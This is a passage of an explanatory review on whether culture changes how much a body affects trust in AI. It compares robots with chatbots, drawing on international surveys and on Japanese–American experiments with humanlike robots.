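# Cross-cultural differences in accepting embodied and disembodied AI agents

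## The question and the terms it needs

People's trust in artificial intelligence (AI) varies with their country and with the form the AI takes. Some AI systems have bodies, as robots do, and others reach users only through text or voice. The best-known claim about culture and AI is that East Asians, especially the Japanese, are more comfortable with robots than Europeans and Americans are. Even if that is true, it leaves open whether this greater comfort is specific to robots or extends to all AI. The narrower question is whether having a body affects trust in AI more in some countries than in others.

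Suppose hospitals in two countries give patients advice after surgery, such as when to change a dressing and what temperature should worry them. In each hospital, half the patients get the advice from a chatbot on their phones, and the other half get the same sentences from a robot at the bedside. If patients in one country trust both the chatbot and the robot more than patients in the other country do, the difference may reflect attitudes to AI, hospitals or questionnaires, and need not involve the robot's body. But suppose patients in both countries trust the chatbot equally, and patients in only one country trust the robot more than the chatbot. Then the robot's body affects trust only in that country, and a company running both hospitals would have a reason to buy robots only there.

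### Agents with and without bodies

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts through a physical body, such as a humanoid, a delivery robot or a robot vacuum cleaner. A disembodied agent, such as a chatbot or a loan-scoring algorithm, also runs on a computer, but its users encounter it only as software. *Who Gets More Trust—AI or Humans, and Why?* (Zhang, Jing and Gu, 2026) makes much the same distinction.

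Real products are harder to classify. Before their questionnaire, Zhang and colleagues gave participants in China and the United States examples of both kinds of AI. They listed household smart speakers, robot vacuum cleaners, drones and military robots as embodied, and chatbots, Apple's voice assistant Siri and Tmall Genie as disembodied. But Tmall Genie is Alibaba's line of smart speakers, so a respondent who owned one could reasonably have put it in either group. A smart speaker has a casing and picks up sound in a room, but it cannot move or handle anything. The examples of embodied AI also vary so much that a single rating may average a respondent's feelings about robot vacuum cleaners and military robots. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may not have been equally clear to everyone.

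Definitions of embodiment differ on whether on-screen characters count. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, count any agent with a visible representation as embodied, including a virtual human on a screen, and record separately whether the agent is physical or virtual. Under the definition given above, an animated nurse on a tablet is disembodied, because it has no physical body through which to sense or act. A finding that "embodiment" raises trust may therefore apply to on-screen characters rather than physical agents.

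Having a body is also different from resembling a person. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* distinguishes human-likeness, a property of an agent's looks and speech, from anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. People may well anthropomorphize a chatbot with a name and a sympathetic manner more than a robot arm in a factory.

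### Trust and acceptance

Trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to an agent's actions, in the expectation that it will do what one needs. This definition is adapted from one published in 1995 by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, which Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe as the most widely used. Lee and See themselves treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, because factors other than trust also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

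Acceptance is the willingness to use an agent or to tolerate its presence, and it can exist without trust. A patient may let a robot stay at the bedside because the nurses are busy, but ignore its advice. Similarly, a country could have robots in every hospital and little trust in them. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases of people who say they trust a system but do not use it, and of people who say they distrust a system but follow it anyway. In one cross-cultural study it cites, participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either.

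Some philosophers argue that people can't genuinely trust AI, only rely on it as they rely on a chair, because trust is a response to another's good will and a machine has none. Everett and colleagues answer that people may treat AI as something to trust whether or not the philosophers are right. Participants in one experiment found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

What people mean by "trust" can vary from one agent to another. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in an agent's performance (does it work?) from moral trust (is it honest, does it mean well?). They cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, in which performance predicted trust in every type of AI but mattered relatively more for general algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. This pattern groups cars with algorithms and robots with chatbots,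 rather than separating embodied agents from software, which suggests that an agent's social role can matter as much as its physical form.

### Two accounts of how people treat machines

One account, called "computers are social actors" (CASA), is that people apply to machines the rules they apply to each other. It grew out of experiments by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues in the 1990s. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass reported that people are polite to computers and respond differently to a computer with a female voice than to one with a male voice. Participants did not have to believe that the computer had feelings. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) described the behaviour as mindless, meaning that a social cue sets off a social habit before the person has thought about what gave the cue. Reeves and Nass explained this by evolution, arguing that the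 brain never needed a separate way of responding to machines because, for nearly all of human history, only living creatures, mostly other humans, showed rich social behaviour.

The politeness experiment shows how the argument works. Students took a lesson and a test on a desktop computer, which then displayed praise of its own teaching. Some students rated the computer's performance on that same machine, and others on an identical machine in the next room. If people treat a computer only as a tool, the room should not affect their ratings. In the original experiment, published in 1994, the average score was 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other one. People similarly soften their verdict on an interviewer who asks for it in person. However, each group had only ten students. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure with 132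 participants and found an average of 5.7 in both rooms.

Heyselaar concludes that the effect may hold only while a technology is new, but the replication leaves other explanations open. As Heyselaar points out, participants today may assume that all computers share data, and so may have been polite in both rooms. The original participants were also students at Stanford, while the later ones came from a Dutch university, so the two groups were separated by country as well as by thirty years. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) holds that the core assumption of CASA remains valid, with desktop computers as a possible exception.

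According to the rival account, the unique agent hypothesis, people have separate expectations for machines. In a common version, the "perfect automation schema", people expect machines to make almost no errors and so forgive their mistakes less readily than a person's. Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues tested the two accounts with real money in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*. Over five rounds, 44 participants lent between 1 and 13 dollars a time to a partner, either a person or a small humanoid robot, who ran a virtual maze for profit. In two of the rounds, the partner let the participant down through poor play, self-serving play or a broken promise. These failures damaged trust in the robot and in the person to a similar degree, which fits CASA. But participants came to lend more to the robot than to the person as the game went on, which fits CASA less well.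 Neither result is firm, because the study had so few participants.

There is also evidence against the perfect automation schema. In *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues describe people trusting AI advisers less than human experts throughout, with trust falling after an error and recovering in the same way for both.

The broadest test comes from Zhou and colleagues, who pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with an artificial or a human partner of equal performance. Trust differed by only 0.02 standard deviations when researchers measured it by behaviour and 0.11 when they measured it by self-report. Neither gap was distinguishable from zero, though the evidence that self-reported trust is equal was ambiguous. But people behaved less generously towards artificial partners, by 0.65 standard deviations, and credited them with less capacity for intentional action,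 by 0.71. Each account is therefore partly right. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, so their review hardly covers today's chatbots. Equal trust also does not show that people follow the same rules, since someone may trust a friend and a calculator equally for quite different reasons.

Recent chatbots have made the dispute harder to settle. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the CASA experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas a current chatbot adapts to its user and retains information between exchanges. That might make chatbots more like social partners. But *From Micro-Cognition to Self-Construction* (2026) reports preliminary observations that some users of very capable models want speed and precision and may find tact a waste of time, as if they were using a powerful tool. *The impact of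 college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a middle position, in which people with enough experience may replace the habits they learned with humans with new ones learned with machines.

The two accounts have different implications for the two hospitals. If patients apply human rules, the robot at the bedside offers more social cues than the chatbot does, and local customs about strangers and carers should carry over to it, so a body could easily matter more in one culture than in another. If patients have separate expectations for machines, the relevant evidence is what people in each country have learned about machines from work, films or earlier robots. Each account could also be true in a different place. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their Chinese respondents judged embodied AI somewhat as they judge people, while the Americans treated AI as a tool whether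 or not it had a body.

### How researchers measure attitudes

Most of the evidence comes from rating scales. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, had participants rate "Embodied Artificial Intelligence" and "Disembodied Artificial Intelligence" from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 5 (very trustworthy), with one item for each. Longer scales combine several items, which reduces the effect of any one item's wording.

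Many researchers measure attitudes towards robots with the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), which Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues developed in Japan in the 2000s. Respondents rate how far they agree with 14 statements about dealing with robots, the influence of robots on society and robots with emotions. A higher score means more unease. Because the NARS has no items on chatbots, on its own it can show that people in one country are more uneasy about robots than people in another, but not that the robots' bodies are the reason.

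An implicit association test is a timed sorting task meant to reveal associations that people do not report. Participants use two keys to sort words and pictures as fast as they can. Pictures of robots share a key with pleasant words in one round and with unpleasant words in another. Someone who sorts faster when robots are paired with pleasant words presumably associates the two more closely. The result is relative to the category that researchers compare with robots, so a test that compares robots with humans does not measure how people view robots relative to software.

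Researchers also measure trust through behaviour. In an advice-taking task, people make an estimate, see an agent's recommendation and then revise their estimate. The size of the revision shows how much they relied on the agent. In a trust game, like the one with the maze, the measure is the amount of money lent. Everett and colleagues caution that an AI system is unlikely to value money as a person does, so a game designed for two humans may not work as well with an AI. Some researchers also record bodily signs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, report that lower skin conductance, a sign of lower arousal, is associated with greater trust in automation.

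### The country-by-embodiment interaction

Let E be a population's average trust in embodied agents and D its average trust in disembodied ones. The difference, E − D, is that population's embodiment effect. It is positive where people trust robots more than software and negative where they trust them less. The country-by-embodiment interaction is the difference between two countries' embodiment effects:

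interaction = (E − D) in country A − (E − D) in country B

The invented figures below, on a scale from 1 to 5, show how far this quantity can part company with general warmth towards AI.

| Invented case | E in A | D in A | E in B | D in B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is warmer to both kinds | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |
| A is warmer to robots only | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 |
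| Equal overall, opposite preferences | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 − (−0.4) = 0.8 |

In the top row, people in country A trust robots 0.8 points more than people in country B do. They also trust software 0.8 points more, so a body adds 0.4 points of trust in both countries and the interaction is zero. In the bottom row, the two countries have the same average trust in AI, 3.4, but the interaction is the largest of the three.

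Rearranged, the same formula is the gap between the countries on robots minus the gap between them on software. A survey that covers only robots measures only the first gap, and would find it widest in the top row, where the interaction is zero. Subtracting also helps if people in country A add half a point to every answer out of politeness, because the half point cancels out.

A body may make a statistically significant difference in country A and fall just short of significance in country B, even though the two effects are almost the same size. Only a direct test of the difference between the effects can show an interaction, and that test needs more data. If each participant rates only one kind of agent, and answers vary equally in every group, each group must be twice as large to give the interaction the same margin of error as a simple comparison of two groups.

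## What international surveys show about software and robots

Most large international polls ask about "AI" without specifying a kind, so respondents may be thinking of a chatbot, a robot or nothing in particular. Only a few ask specifically about machines with a physical body.

### How countries differ on AI in general

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how people in 25 countries felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. It asked whether they were more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans and Italians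 were mainly concerned, the largest shares in the survey. South Korea had the smallest share, 16%. South Korea and Israel were the only countries where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

Japan looks much less distinctive. In Japan, 28% of adults were mainly concerned about AI, 16% were mainly excited and 55% were equally both, while the German figures were 29%, 17% and 53%. Japan had a smaller share of mainly concerned people than any of the ten European countries, but Germany and Sweden were within three percentage points of it, and more Swedes were mainly excited (22%). Unfamiliarity with AI does not obviously explain why so few Japanese adults were mainly excited, since 53% had heard or read a lot about it, the largest share in the survey, compared with 21% in South Korea.

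Pew extended the survey to 37 countries in 2026, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports growing concern in some of them. *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), from the Russian news agency АПН, lists some of the country figures. The share of people who were mainly concerned was 53% in Australia, 52% in the United States and Brazil, and 50% in Canada, between two and five points higher than a year earlier. In South Korea, people who were mainly excited still outnumbered those who were mainly concerned. But 76% of South Koreans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, a share matched only in Australia, and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor, the largest share in any country surveyed. South Koreans seem fairly relaxed about AI in daily life but very gloomy about its economic effects.

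The public relations firm Edelman polled people in China, which Pew's 2025 survey did not cover, and asked directly about trust. Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports on an online survey of about 1,000 people in each of five countries, conducted in October 2025. Respondents rated their trust in AI on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. By that measure, 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in the United Kingdom and 32% in the United States. Since November 2023, trust had risen by 14 percentage points in Brazil and 9 in China, but only 2 in the United States.

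Edelman also asked whether people embraced or rejected the growing use of AI. In China, 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it, compared with 17% and 49% in the United States. China leads on both questions, but its 87% trust figure is well above the 54% who embraced growing use, so many people who trust AI don't embrace more of it.

The best source for a trust figure from Japan is *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries* (Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues, 2026). It analyses responses from 11,259 adults aged 18 to 75 who had used AI, surveyed in autumn 2024. Participants rated their trust in "AI in general" from 1 ("I do not trust at all") to 7 ("I trust completely"). Brazil (4.55) and South Africa (4.45) had the highest averages. Japan came third with 3.81, just ahead of Portugal (3.79), and Ireland came last with 3.01. The American average was 3.42, about a quarter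 of a standard deviation below Japan's.

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so the average Japanese user was mildly distrustful, though less so than users in most of the other countries. Japan stood out less when Cvetkovic and colleagues had participants rate four positive statements, such as "There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence". It ranked sixth, behind countries including Portugal, Finland and Poland.

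The table below gives results for the countries that appear in at least two of these three surveys, plus China and South Korea. A dash means the survey did not cover the country.

| Country | Mainly concerned / mainly excited, % (Poushter and colleagues) | Trust AI, % (Edelman) | Average trust, 1–7 (Cvetkovic and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 49 / 13 | – | 3.45 |
| Brazil | 48 / 10 | 67 | 4.55 |
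| China | – | 87 | – |
| France | 35 / 15 | – | 3.19 |
| Germany | 29 / 17 | 39 | 3.14 |
| Italy | 50 / 12 | – | 3.28 |
| Japan | 28 / 16 | – | 3.81 |
| Poland | 37 / 15 | – | 3.22 |
| South Africa | 30 / 18 | – | 4.45 |
| South Korea | 16 / 22 | – | – |
| United Kingdom | 39 / 13 | 36 | – |
| United States | 50 / 10 | 32 | 3.42 |

A country's ranking depends heavily on the question asked. Brazilians are among the most worried people in Pew's survey and the most trusting in the survey by Cvetkovic and colleagues, while Germans show little worry and little trust. Across the nine countries that appear in both surveys, the rank correlation between low concern and high trust is −0.06. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, −1 that one was the reverse of the other, and close to 0 that they were unrelated. If low concern and high trust were both signs of the same warmth towards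 AI, the two orders should be roughly the same.

Nine countries are too few for a precise estimate, and the comparison is between Pew's general public and people who already use AI. Still, if countries can rank in unrelated orders on two questions about "AI" alone, then a difference in rank between an AI question and a robot question may have nothing to do with robots having bodies.

### Why polls disagree about the overall mood

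Pew and Gallup each published results from 37 countries in September 2026, with opposite headline findings. In most of the countries Pew surveyed, more people are concerned than excited about AI. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern across the countries Gallup surveyed, although worry is high in the West. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings are more common than negative ones in 34 countries.

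Differences in wording and answer options could produce much of this disagreement. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans and found that many people choose a middle answer when offered one. In Pew's survey, 37% chose it, while 9% were positive and 52% were negative. Yet all five surveys found more Americans negative than positive, so American pessimism does not depend on one pollster's phrasing. GZERO Media (2026) describes another poll in which the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse.

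People can also be both excited and nervous about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that the two feelings were nearly equally common worldwide and often felt by the same people. Excitement was stronger in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness in Europe and North America. Pew's question asks which feeling is greater, so it can't distinguish people who feel both strongly from people who feel neither. This matters for Japan and South Korea, where more than half of respondents chose Pew's middle option.

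People are less positive about AI when asked whether they are willing to trust it than when asked how they feel about it. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reported that only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI regularly and 83% expected it to bring a wide range of benefits.

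### Where Japan, South Korea and China part company

Attitudes to AI differ between China, Japan and South Korea. Enthusiasm is most clearly widespread in China, which leads Edelman's poll. China and Indonesia are also among the countries most optimistic about products and services that use AI, according to 2025 data in the AI Index from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Japan is among the least optimistic in the same data. South Korea falls somewhere between China and Japan. Few South Koreans are mainly worried or mainly excited about AI in daily life, and a large majority expect job losses.

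Income, experience with AI and habits of answering questionnaires may explain some of these differences. Japanese respondents might, for instance, prefer the middle of a scale whatever the subject. Taken at face value, though, the figures show little general enthusiasm for AI in Japan, so such enthusiasm is a poor explanation for any unusual comfort with robots there.

Japanese opinion may also be changing. The American polling firm Morning Consult asks about particular products, and its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) calls Japan "a case study in AI trust takeoff". However, АПН lists Japan among the countries where concern about AI has grown noticeably among the young. Both reports could be right, since a person can come to rely on a chatbot while worrying more about what such systems will do to society.

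Morning Consult measures trust in ChatGPT and in Gemini, Google's AI model and chatbot, both of which are strictly disembodied agents. Trust in both rose over the year in nearly every country the firm tracks. Net trust (the share of people who trust a product minus the share who distrust it) averages about 50 points in Africa, South America and Asia. Distrust is almost entirely confined to rich English-speaking countries. So at least part of the difference between Asia and the English-speaking world appears with software alone. But people who rate a brand may be judging the company as much as the software, and an average for all of Asia doesn't give separate results for Japan, South Korea or China.

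### Driverless cars and surgical robots

The best recent evidence on machines with bodies comes from the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes ask people in many countries the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports results from the ISSP's 2024 module on digital life, which covers 29 countries. It examines whether people worry that AI will take over many jobs now done by humans, whether they would be comfortable riding in a driverless car, and whether they would be comfortable having a robot operate on them.

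Across the 29 countries, about six in ten people worried about jobs, 57% were uncomfortable with the driverless car, and about half were uncomfortable with the robot surgeon. Attitudes differed within Asia. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable with both machines, while people in the Philippines were the most concerned on all three questions. Americans were more worried than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to average on robotic surgery.

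These questions measure trust more directly than a question about excitement does, because respondents have to imagine putting their own bodies at risk. A driverless car is clearly an embodied agent, but a surgical robot is harder to classify. Surgeons control most of the robots now in operating theatres, so one respondent may picture a machine working alone while another pictures a doctor at the controls. Neither the car nor the surgical robot looks like a person, and people who are comfortable with them may not be comfortable with a humanoid that helps an old man out of bed.

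The American results show that treating "robots" as one category can mislead. The car and the surgical robot both have bodies, yet Americans are unusually wary of one and about average on the other. Having a body therefore cannot fully explain the difference, and the task, the setting and the news people have read about each machine must also matter.

Nationality is also a weak predictor of an individual's attitudes. Bautista and colleagues calculate that differences between countries account for only about 5 to 7% of the variance in these attitudes, and that the rest is among people in the same country. Country averages therefore vary much less than individuals do. If the countries' share of the variance is 6%, the standard deviation of the country averages is about a quarter of the standard deviation among all respondents, because standard deviation is the square root of variance and the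 square root of 0.06 is roughly 0.24.

The same calculation on the averages and standard deviations that Cvetkovic and colleagues give yields a country share of about 10% for trust in AI in general. The ISSP figure is no larger, so the comparison offers no support for the idea that culture shapes reactions to robots more strongly than reactions to AI in general. The comparison is rough, because the two surveys cover different sets of countries and ask different questions, and most of the 10% comes from the high averages in Brazil and South Africa.

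Older polls on robots are less helpful for comparing East and West. The European Commission's Eurobarometer has no Japanese, Korean or Chinese respondents. In its 2012 survey, 70% of people in the European Union had a positive view of robots, although 60% wanted to ban them from caring for children, the elderly or disabled people. The positive share was 61% in 2017, but the 2017 question covered "robots and artificial intelligence" together, so it is hard to say whether opinion of robots had declined. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, covers countries well beyond Europe. In its 2021 wave, about two-thirds of people worldwide said they would not feel safe in a car without a human driver.

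### Whether countries keep their places

Japan, South Korea and the United States have results on both AI in general and the two machines.

| Country | AI in daily life (Poushter and colleagues) | Driverless cars (Bautista and colleagues) | Robotic surgery (Bautista and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Sixth-smallest share mainly concerned of 25 countries; excitement at the median | More comfortable | More comfortable |
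| South Korea | Smallest share mainly concerned; more excited than concerned | More comfortable | More comfortable |
| United States | Joint largest share mainly concerned | More concerned than average | Close to average |

South Korea is at the relaxed end of the scale for AI in daily life, driverless cars and surgical robots. The United States holds the same position on driverless cars as on AI in daily life, but is closer to the middle on surgical robots.

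Whether Japan ranks higher on acceptance of robots than on acceptance of AI in general depends on which general question is used for comparison. Japan was already among the countries where a smaller share of people are mainly concerned about AI, so its comfort with the two machines fits its general attitude. On excitement about AI, or the optimism measured in the AI Index, Japan ranks in the middle or at the bottom, but it ranks near the top on comfort with the machines. This second comparison could support the idea of a special Japanese affinity for robots. The first seems fairer, because concern about AI and discomfort with a driverless car are both negative reactions, while excitement about AI and comfort with a car are quite different feelings. On the first comparison, the surveys give little sign that Japan's position relative to other countries changes when the question is about a machine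 with a body.

The table does not include China. If China led on robots, that would be unsurprising given the 87% in Edelman's poll, and it would not by itself be evidence of an interaction.

Subtracting a country's score in one poll from its score in another also does not measure the effect of embodiment, because the polls ask unrelated questions and some report percentages while others report averages on a seven-point scale. They also differ in how fully they describe the AI's form, as the next table shows.

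| Source | What respondents judged | Whether the question names a body |
|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues | The increased use of AI in daily life | No |
| Edelman | Trust in AI, and its growing use | No |
| Stanford HAI | Products and services that use AI | No |
| Cvetkovic and colleagues | AI in general | Robots appear in the definition but have no rating of their own |
| Morning Consult | ChatGPT and Gemini | No, software only |
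| Bautista and colleagues | Job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery | Yes, for two of the three |

Survey questions that don't mention a physical body may still lead respondents to think of one kind of agent. When Edelman asked about AI at work, it gave machine learning, natural language processing and generative AI as examples, all of which are software. Cvetkovic and colleagues told participants that AI can be built into computers, robots and devices with sensors and cameras. An American who pictured ChatGPT when answering Edelman's survey and a robot when answering Cvetkovic and colleagues' would have been rating two different things, though both surveys called them AI.

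Cvetkovic and colleagues also asked how often people used robots such as vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, and how often they used chatbots and language tools. Their data could show whether frequent users of household robots trust AI more than frequent users of chatbots do. But each participant gave only one rating of AI, so the data cannot show how much the same person trusts each kind of agent.

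The ISSP comes closest to asking the same people about both software and robots, because it put its questions on cars, surgery and jobs to the same respondents. But the jobs question is a poor measure of trust in software. The AI that takes a job may be an accounting program or a robot arm, and people may fear for their jobs precisely because they think the technology works well. South Koreans fit this description, since they are comfortable in driverless cars and, in Pew's survey, expected mass job losses. A future round could fill the gap with one more question, such as whether people would be comfortable having a computer program diagnose an illness, whose answers could be compared with those on robotic surgery. Zhang and colleagues did ask the same respondents matching trust questions about embodied and disembodied AI, but only in China and the United States.

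## The view that East Asian traditions favour robots as social partners

The best-known explanation of East Asian attitudes concerns robots as social partners, rather than as tools such as driverless cars. Its supporters argue that people raised among Shinto, Buddhist and related traditions see less of a divide between humans and things, and so find it easier to accept a robot as a carer or companion. This claim is compatible with Japan's middling enthusiasm for AI in the polls, since those polls include few questions about machines as companions.

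### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Western thought separates what people make from what is natural, and reserves minds and full moral worth for humans.
2. Shinto, Buddhist and related traditions draw both lines less sharply.
3. These habits of thought persist in people who no longer hold the religious beliefs behind them.
4. A machine that behaves like a social partner therefore unsettles Westerners more, and East Asians find it easier to treat as a companion.

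Frédéric Kaplan, then at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, made an early case for the first two steps in *Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?* (2004), which compares aspects of Japanese culture with Western myths and novels about artificial beings. Kamide, Horikawa and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative psychological evaluation of a robotic avatar in Dubai and Japan*, summarise him as arguing that Westerners tend to treat the artificial and the natural as opposites, while Japanese culture treats them as continuous. Kaplan also suggested that Westerners use machines to explain themselves, as when the invention of the pump let people describe the heart as one. People who think this way have a reason to be uneasy about humanoids, because each new ability machines gain leaves fewer that only humans have.

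*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that early societies in both East and West may have been widely animist, believing that objects and natural things could have a spirit or inner life. The two regions diverged over the last 3,000 years. Medieval Christians ranked everything in a "great chain of being", which rose from rocks through plants, animals and humans to angels and God. Belief in the chain faded, but many Westerners kept a secular version of it, anthropocentrism, the view that only humans have value in themselves. Shinto kept the belief that *kami* (spirits or deities) live in seas, mountains and flowers.

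Yam and colleagues connect this history to robots through two findings from social psychology. People favour members of their own group, so those who sharply separate humans from everything else place machines in the out-group. People also resent threats to their standing, so someone who believes that humans belong at the top may see a capable machine as a threat both to jobs and to what makes humans special.

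Yam and colleagues defend the third step against the possible objection that these societies are now too secular. They argue that old ways of life can outlast the conditions that produced them. In China, people from regions that historically farmed rice still tend to think differently from people in wheat-farming regions, even though many have presumably never farmed. In Japan, over 80% of people take part in some Shinto practices, and pet funerals are not unusual. A 400-year-old temple in Kyoto has a robot, Mindar, that delivers Buddhist sermons. A German Protestant church introduced a blessing robot in 2017, but the idea did not spread. These two examples are only anecdotal, and a temple may buy a robot mainly to attract visitors.

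In *The Buddha in the Robot*, published in Japanese in 1974, the roboticist Masahiro Mori drew on Buddhism to argue that robots have buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment, and that humans and machines should not be master and slave. In a better-known short essay from 1970, on the "uncanny valley", he proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more humanlike, until a robot looks almost human and the warmth gives way to eeriness. One of his examples was a prosthetic hand that looks real until someone shakes it and finds it cold. He advised designers to avoid this effect by keeping robots less humanlike. Mori evidently saw no conflict between believing that robots have buddha-nature and finding some of them eerie, so the belief does not by itself make people comfortable with robots.

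Other objections come from within the traditions. Matsuzaki (2010) accepts that Buddhist and Shinto thought treats the distinction between humans and other beings as fleeting, but argues that hidden human-centred values have consistently justified human domination of nature and technology. Yam and colleagues themselves expect that the Confucian duty to look after one's parents could turn people against robots in nursing homes. This exception is serious because caring for the elderly is one of the main jobs intended for social robots.

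Yam and colleagues propose a third explanation, exposure, alongside the historical and religious ones. Japanese children grow up with Astro Boy and Doraemon, a robot cat who helps a young boy out of trouble, while Americans grow up with *The Terminator*. People in Asia may also encounter more real robots. Exposure could reinforce the effect of tradition or explain the whole difference by itself. Yam and colleagues say that most of the mechanisms they propose are untested.

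### Humanlike robots in Japan and the United States

If a sharp line between humans and machines causes discomfort, making a robot more humanlike should disturb Americans more than Japanese people. Castelo and Sarvary (2022) tested this in three online experiments with 1,189 people, reported in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Comfort with Humanlike Robots*. Each participant saw a picture and rated how creeped out, uneasy and unnerved they would feel interacting with what it showed. Castelo and Sarvary reversed the ratings, so 10 means complete comfort.

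The first experiment used three home robots: Jibo and Kuri, which look little like people, and Nadine, an android with humanlike skin and hair. The second added a photograph of the woman Nadine is modelled on. Some participants were told that she was human and others that she was a robot. In the third experiment, all participants saw Pepper, a moderately humanlike robot, and read either that it could understand and express emotions or that it could not.

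| Experiment | What participants saw | Average comfort, Americans | Average comfort, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jibo | 7.24 | 6.15 |
| 1 | Kuri | 7.20 | 6.22 |
| 1 | Nadine | 4.87 | 5.47 |
| 2 | Kuri | 6.77 | 6.97 |
| 2 | Nadine | 3.34 | 5.19 |
| 2 | Woman labelled as a robot | 4.61 | 5.68 |
| 2 | Same woman labelled as a human | 8.35 | 7.42 |
| 3 | Pepper without emotions | 6.78 | 5.02 |
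| 3 | Pepper with emotions | 5.86 | 5.64 |

The two photographs of the woman give the cleanest comparison because only the label differs. Calling her a robot lowered comfort by 3.7 points among American participants and by 1.7 among Japanese participants. These drops are close to a direct measure of the effect of the category "machine", which was about twice as large among the Americans.

The results do not support the idea that the Japanese simply love robots. Americans were significantly more comfortable than Japanese participants with both Jibo and Kuri in the first experiment, and their average comfort was higher for both versions of Pepper. The Japanese participants did show a weaker aversion to human likeness.

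Even that could partly reflect how participants use rating scales. The Japanese averages all lie between 5.0 and 7.4, while the American averages range from 3.3 to 8.4. If Japanese participants avoid the ends of a scale, any change to a robot will seem to affect them less. But this can't explain the third experiment, in which emotions made Americans less comfortable with Pepper and Japanese participants more comfortable. That reversal is the best evidence here for the cultural view, although the increase among Japanese participants was only borderline significant.

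In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants rated a service robot as more humanlike and warmer than American participants did, but no more competent. The Chinese participants seem to have liked the robot more, which fits the idea that the cultural difference is about companionship.

Results from Dubai are harder to reconcile with this view. Kamide and colleagues showed 120 people there and 120 in Japan a video of an android receptionist that a woman operated remotely. The Dubai participants felt significantly less discomfort with the android than those in Japan, although 104 of the 120 were Muslims or Christians, whose traditions supposedly make humanlike machines disturbing. Kamide and colleagues had thought that a city with so many nationalities might be more open to a new kind of social being. Whatever the reason, a contrast between Japan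 and the United States may depend as much on something unusual about Americans as on Shinto.

### Whether animism is the reason

Castelo and Sarvary also asked participants to what extent robots have a soul, on an 11-point scale starting at "not at all". The Japanese average was 2.9 and the American 0.7. Japanese participants also credited robots with more consciousness (3.2 against 1.4) and somewhat more of a mind (3.0 against 2.3). These differences fit the cultural view, but the averages are low, and 2.9 hardly suggests a belief that robots have souls. Among Japanese participants who read about the emotional Pepper, the correlation between these beliefs and comfort was 0.25, so the beliefs account for about 6% of the variation in comfort.

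A much larger survey gives less support to the animist explanation. In *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023) questioned 1,802 adults in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants saw pictures of three humanoid robots and then rated how acceptable it was to mistreat a robot in 13 situations. These included repeatedly firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods, leaving one out in the rain, and calling one too ugly to stand at an entrance.

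Japanese participants disapproved more than American participants, by 0.54 standard deviations. In a random pair of one Japanese and one American participant, the Japanese participant would be the more disapproving about 65% of the time.

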